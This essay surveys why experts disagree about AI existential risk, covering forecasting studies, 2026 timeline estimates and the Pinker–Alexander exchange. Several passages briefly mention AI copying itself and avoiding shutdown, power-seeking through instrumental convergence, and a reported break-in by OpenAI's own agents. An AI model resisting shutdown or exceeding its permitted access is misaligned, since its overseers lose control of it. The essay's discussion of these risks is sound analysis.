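The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave its participants far more than five minutes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the institute's *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 22 participants were eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

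Each participant spent about 25 to 100 hours on the project, and by the end they could summarise their opponents' arguments well. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. This is a problem for Field's suggestion, because these sceptics had learned the arguments and still weren't persuaded.

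The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, the institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

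The two groups nearly agreed about the much longer term. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance at 40 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon dangerous AI would arrive. If it takes centuries, people have time to notice problems and fix them.

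New evidence may not bring such people closer together. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and a worried expert puts it at 20 percent. Both see the same alarming result and agree that it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the sceptic to about 1.2 percent and the expert to about 71 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To move from 0.12 percent to even odds, the sceptic would need evidence more than 800 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

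The project is the best evidence that careful people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree widely. But its twenty-two participants cannot represent everyone who has thought about AI, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. They made their estimates years before the results of 2026.

### The premises that divide them

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared experts who had not necessarily met. The study used the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series mostly about science and technology. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. A third model combined the results, and people checked a sample.

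The researchers found 209 conclusions about extinction and other existential risks, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. The two conclusions were inconsistent in 82 percent of the pairs. The researchers then used the models to look for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

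The table compares the premises people disagreed about with the premises they used. If disagreement were spread evenly, the two columns for each debate would match:

| Type of premise | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: all premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
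| What is already true | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. In both debates, causes and forecasts made up a larger share of the guests' disagreements than of their premises, and facts and values a smaller share. Values were more prominent in a third debate, about whether AI companions are good for people, because a speaker might accept that a chatbot made users less lonely and still deny that this was real companionship. That debate had too few conclusions to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

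Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about causes, so they could share all the same values and still reach opposite conclusions. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs, as spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. He also thinks the history of countermeasures is no guide to a failure that nobody survives.

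These results make it harder to explain the dispute as denial of plain facts, at least among people invited on to this podcast. But Fridman's guests mostly talk about technology, so the interviews may give them little occasion to disagree about values. The researchers answer that their method also recovered unstated premises, including many about values, but a language model can only guess at those. The researchers also pooled eight years of interviews, and some remarks that were forecasts in 2018 concern things that AI can now do. A guest who still rejected them today would be disagreeing about a fact.

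Koçak and colleagues conclude from this distinction that evidence can settle forecasts and research can test claims about causes, but people have to negotiate over values. They warn that disagreements about AI's future could become conflicts of identity, which would be much harder to resolve. The experiments on moral arguments suggest one way this could happen.

### Forecasts in 2026

Recent forecasts show how far apart informed people still are:

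| Who | Asked or published | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation: median 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April and May 2026 | The same milestone, on the same assumption: median 2047 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation: median 2040; an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029: about 20% |
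| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028: 35% to 65% |

The institute published the panel's dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These dates are the hardest to compare with the others because the panel had to assume that the milestone would arrive by 2100. Without that assumption, the median dates would be the same or later. The panel also answered before OpenAI's mathematical results in October and METR's reports in the autumn, so some members may have changed their minds.

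But the differences in wording and timing are unlikely to explain a gap of about twenty years. Erdil's forecast is particularly informative because he runs a company that aims to automate all work and would presumably be glad to do it soon, yet his median falls well after 2028. Believers who expect AI to transform the economy can therefore disagree by more than a decade about when it will.

*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, used two surveys to compare the company's staff with the public. Among staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which fits the podcast study, where experts disagreed more about the future than about the present. The staff work for a company that will profit if they are right,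 and those who responded may have been the most enthusiastic, so the 91 percent figure is better evidence of opinion inside Anthropic than of when AI will be capable of such a discovery.

### What insiders see

One explanation for this gap is that people in AI companies have better information. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written in September 2026 just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, points out that these employees use new models weeks before the public does and see early data on future models months ahead. It contrasts an Anthropic employee, who watches AI improve all day and thinks the danger is obvious, with an ordinary manager, who uses AI to search and tidy up emails and sees no reason for the fuss.

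Both characters are invented, and nobody has measured how much early access changes people's opinions. The explanation also fits poorly with Anthropic's surveys. If staff were more impressed mainly because they had seen better models, they would probably have rated AI's present abilities higher than the public did, but they did not. Perhaps staff are impressed by watching the models improve from month to month, which a question about present abilities would not measure.

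Many people without access to secret models are worried too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Alexander also notes that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Access to secret models therefore can't be the main reason for concern, though it might make insiders expect trouble sooner.

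Outsiders can check insiders' claims about a new model by waiting for its release. A company usually releases a model within weeks or months, and if its employees have been exaggerating in private, the public will find the model disappointing. GPT-5 disappointed many people, but Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts showed that AI has since surprised people more often than it has disappointed them.

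### The company people keep

Axios adds that AI workers spend their nights and weekends with people who share their obsession. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions all help to hold one community together and spread its ideas. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice there, and end up working beside the people whose posts persuaded them, without anyone having introduced them to a good sceptic.

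This is a convincing account of how a community can sustain its beliefs. It does not show how much the community changes its members' minds, because people who already expect superintelligence have the most reason to join. To separate recruitment from persuasion, researchers would need to survey people before they joined and again a few years later. They should do the same with sceptics, who have their own newsletters, conferences and friends.

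People in the same circles still quarrel about what to do. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander argued against "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that worried employees of AI companies should resign and warn the world. Mowshowitz answered in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens, was just as critical in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He objected to a plan in which supposedly responsible companies race to build dangerous AI before anyone else so that they have time to make it safe. All three expect AI to become very powerful, and they could still be influencing one another on that even though they disagree about tactics.

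### Choosing a comparison

Buterin describes two schools of thought that compare AI with different things. People in the first expect a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the internet, so they ask who will share in the benefits. People in the second think superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and wonder why anybody is still building it. Buterin has only medium confidence in his own opinions about AI, and thinks anyone with more than that is "totally crazy".

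Sceptics usually compare AI with earlier technologies, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do with electricity. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) start instead from tasks that people have managed to automate, which computers have generally gone on to do far better and faster than people. At the board game Go, they say, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing to the best. People who reason from Go will expect AI to quickly surpass human scientists too, rather than bring the decades of gradual change that the electricity comparison suggests.

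Evidence can help people choose between these comparisons. Computers advanced through the top levels of human play more slowly in chess than in Go. A computer first beat a grandmaster in tournament chess in 1988, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a better guide to mathematics than to diplomacy. Electricity is a better guide to how quickly hospitals reorganise than to how quickly a company can improve its own software. A forecaster may reasonably use different comparisons for different parts of the question.

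### Pinker against Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander both call themselves rationalists and admire each other's work, so their quarrel shows how informed people can disagree. It began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander complained on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that formal debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, and suggested that any bet should be about a verifiable prediction, not about who persuaded more people. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November.

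Hollis Robbins summarised the exchange a few days later in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each man in the voice of the novelist. Some of their points are about AI and others are about how the opponent thinks:

| | Claims about AI | Claims about the other side's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Pinker** | An intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment; AI depends on chips and electricity that people provide | Doomers pile one doubtful assumption on another; their odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points"; Alexander takes criticism of an idea as an attack on himself |
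| **Alexander** | Each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, and nobody has shown that progress will stop below human level; AI can acquire goals its makers did not intend; people will hand over power to it | Pinker has kept predicting that AI would not improve much, and has not learned from being wrong; he has mocked worried people or promoted others who did |

Alexander's strongest evidence is Pinker's record. In 2022 both joined a discussion about why language models failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two on a table. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could solve them. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". It has improved exponentially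 as measured by METR's time horizons.

These mistakes are good reasons to trust Pinker less as a forecaster of AI. They don't refute his description of intelligence, because a system that is good at some problems and bad at others can still get better at all of them. Alexander's main argument requires only that models keep improving and that no known barrier lies just below human ability, not that we have a perfect definition of intelligence. A sceptic who accepts both premises can still ask how long the improvement will take and what the machines will do with their greater abilities.

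Pinker criticised the believers' reasoning before the exchange, in remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people worried about AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another". This is a fair objection to an argument that fails if any one assumption is false. But if AI could cause a disaster in several separate ways, each additional way makes disaster more likely. A critic therefore has to check whether the argument needs all of its assumptions or describes several ways a disaster could happen.

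The two sides also talk past each other about power. Pinker has ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on a forum thread about an earlier exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, replied that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine might seek power because power helps it do whatever it is trying to do. Most of Field's experts did not know the idea. The commenters were right that the argument does not depend on a lust for power, but Pinker could know the idea and still reject it, arguing that engineers will build machines that pursue limited goals by limited means. He was still asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast released on 27 November.

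If a machine did seek power, Pinker would be reassured that it needs chips and electricity that people control. Alexander expects people to give up that control willingly. They disagree about human behaviour as much as about AI, and there is evidence for both views. Companies already let agents run for long periods with little supervision, but OpenAI shut down part of its system after the break-in by its own agents in July.

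They also disagree about whether odds of extinction like Alexander's mean anything. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) makes a complaint similar to Pinker's about Evan Hubinger's estimate. Like the Cosmos Institute, he objects that there are no past cases to learn from, and he adds that the public will still assume an expert's figure reflects expertise. He is right about how people hear such numbers, but a number still helps show what someone means, because one person's "serious risk" may be 1 percent and another's 30 percent. Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by always calling their figures personal judgements.

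Neither Pinker nor Alexander kept entirely to the subject of AI, and their comments about people don't help a reader judge whether AI is dangerous. Pinker insists that calling a scenario "preposterous" does not insult the people who believe it, and he apologised for any offence. That distinction is sound, but his 2023 remarks about a community's "bad epistemic habit" did criticise people. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage.

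One of their disagreements is about values. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", while Alexander compares people who dismiss it to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Both might be mistaken about whether AI can suffer, but the answer does not affect how capable or dangerous AI is.

Alexander and Pinker also agree about more than their tone suggests. Alexander accepts that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. Pinker supports a commitment to rationality and the original aims of effective altruism, and his first letter appeared under a line saying that the dangers of AI are real. Robbins reports that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban, but the last point oversimplifies Alexander's position. Mowshowitz writes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause,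 and Robbins herself says he thinks the world may need a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research cannot make them safe.
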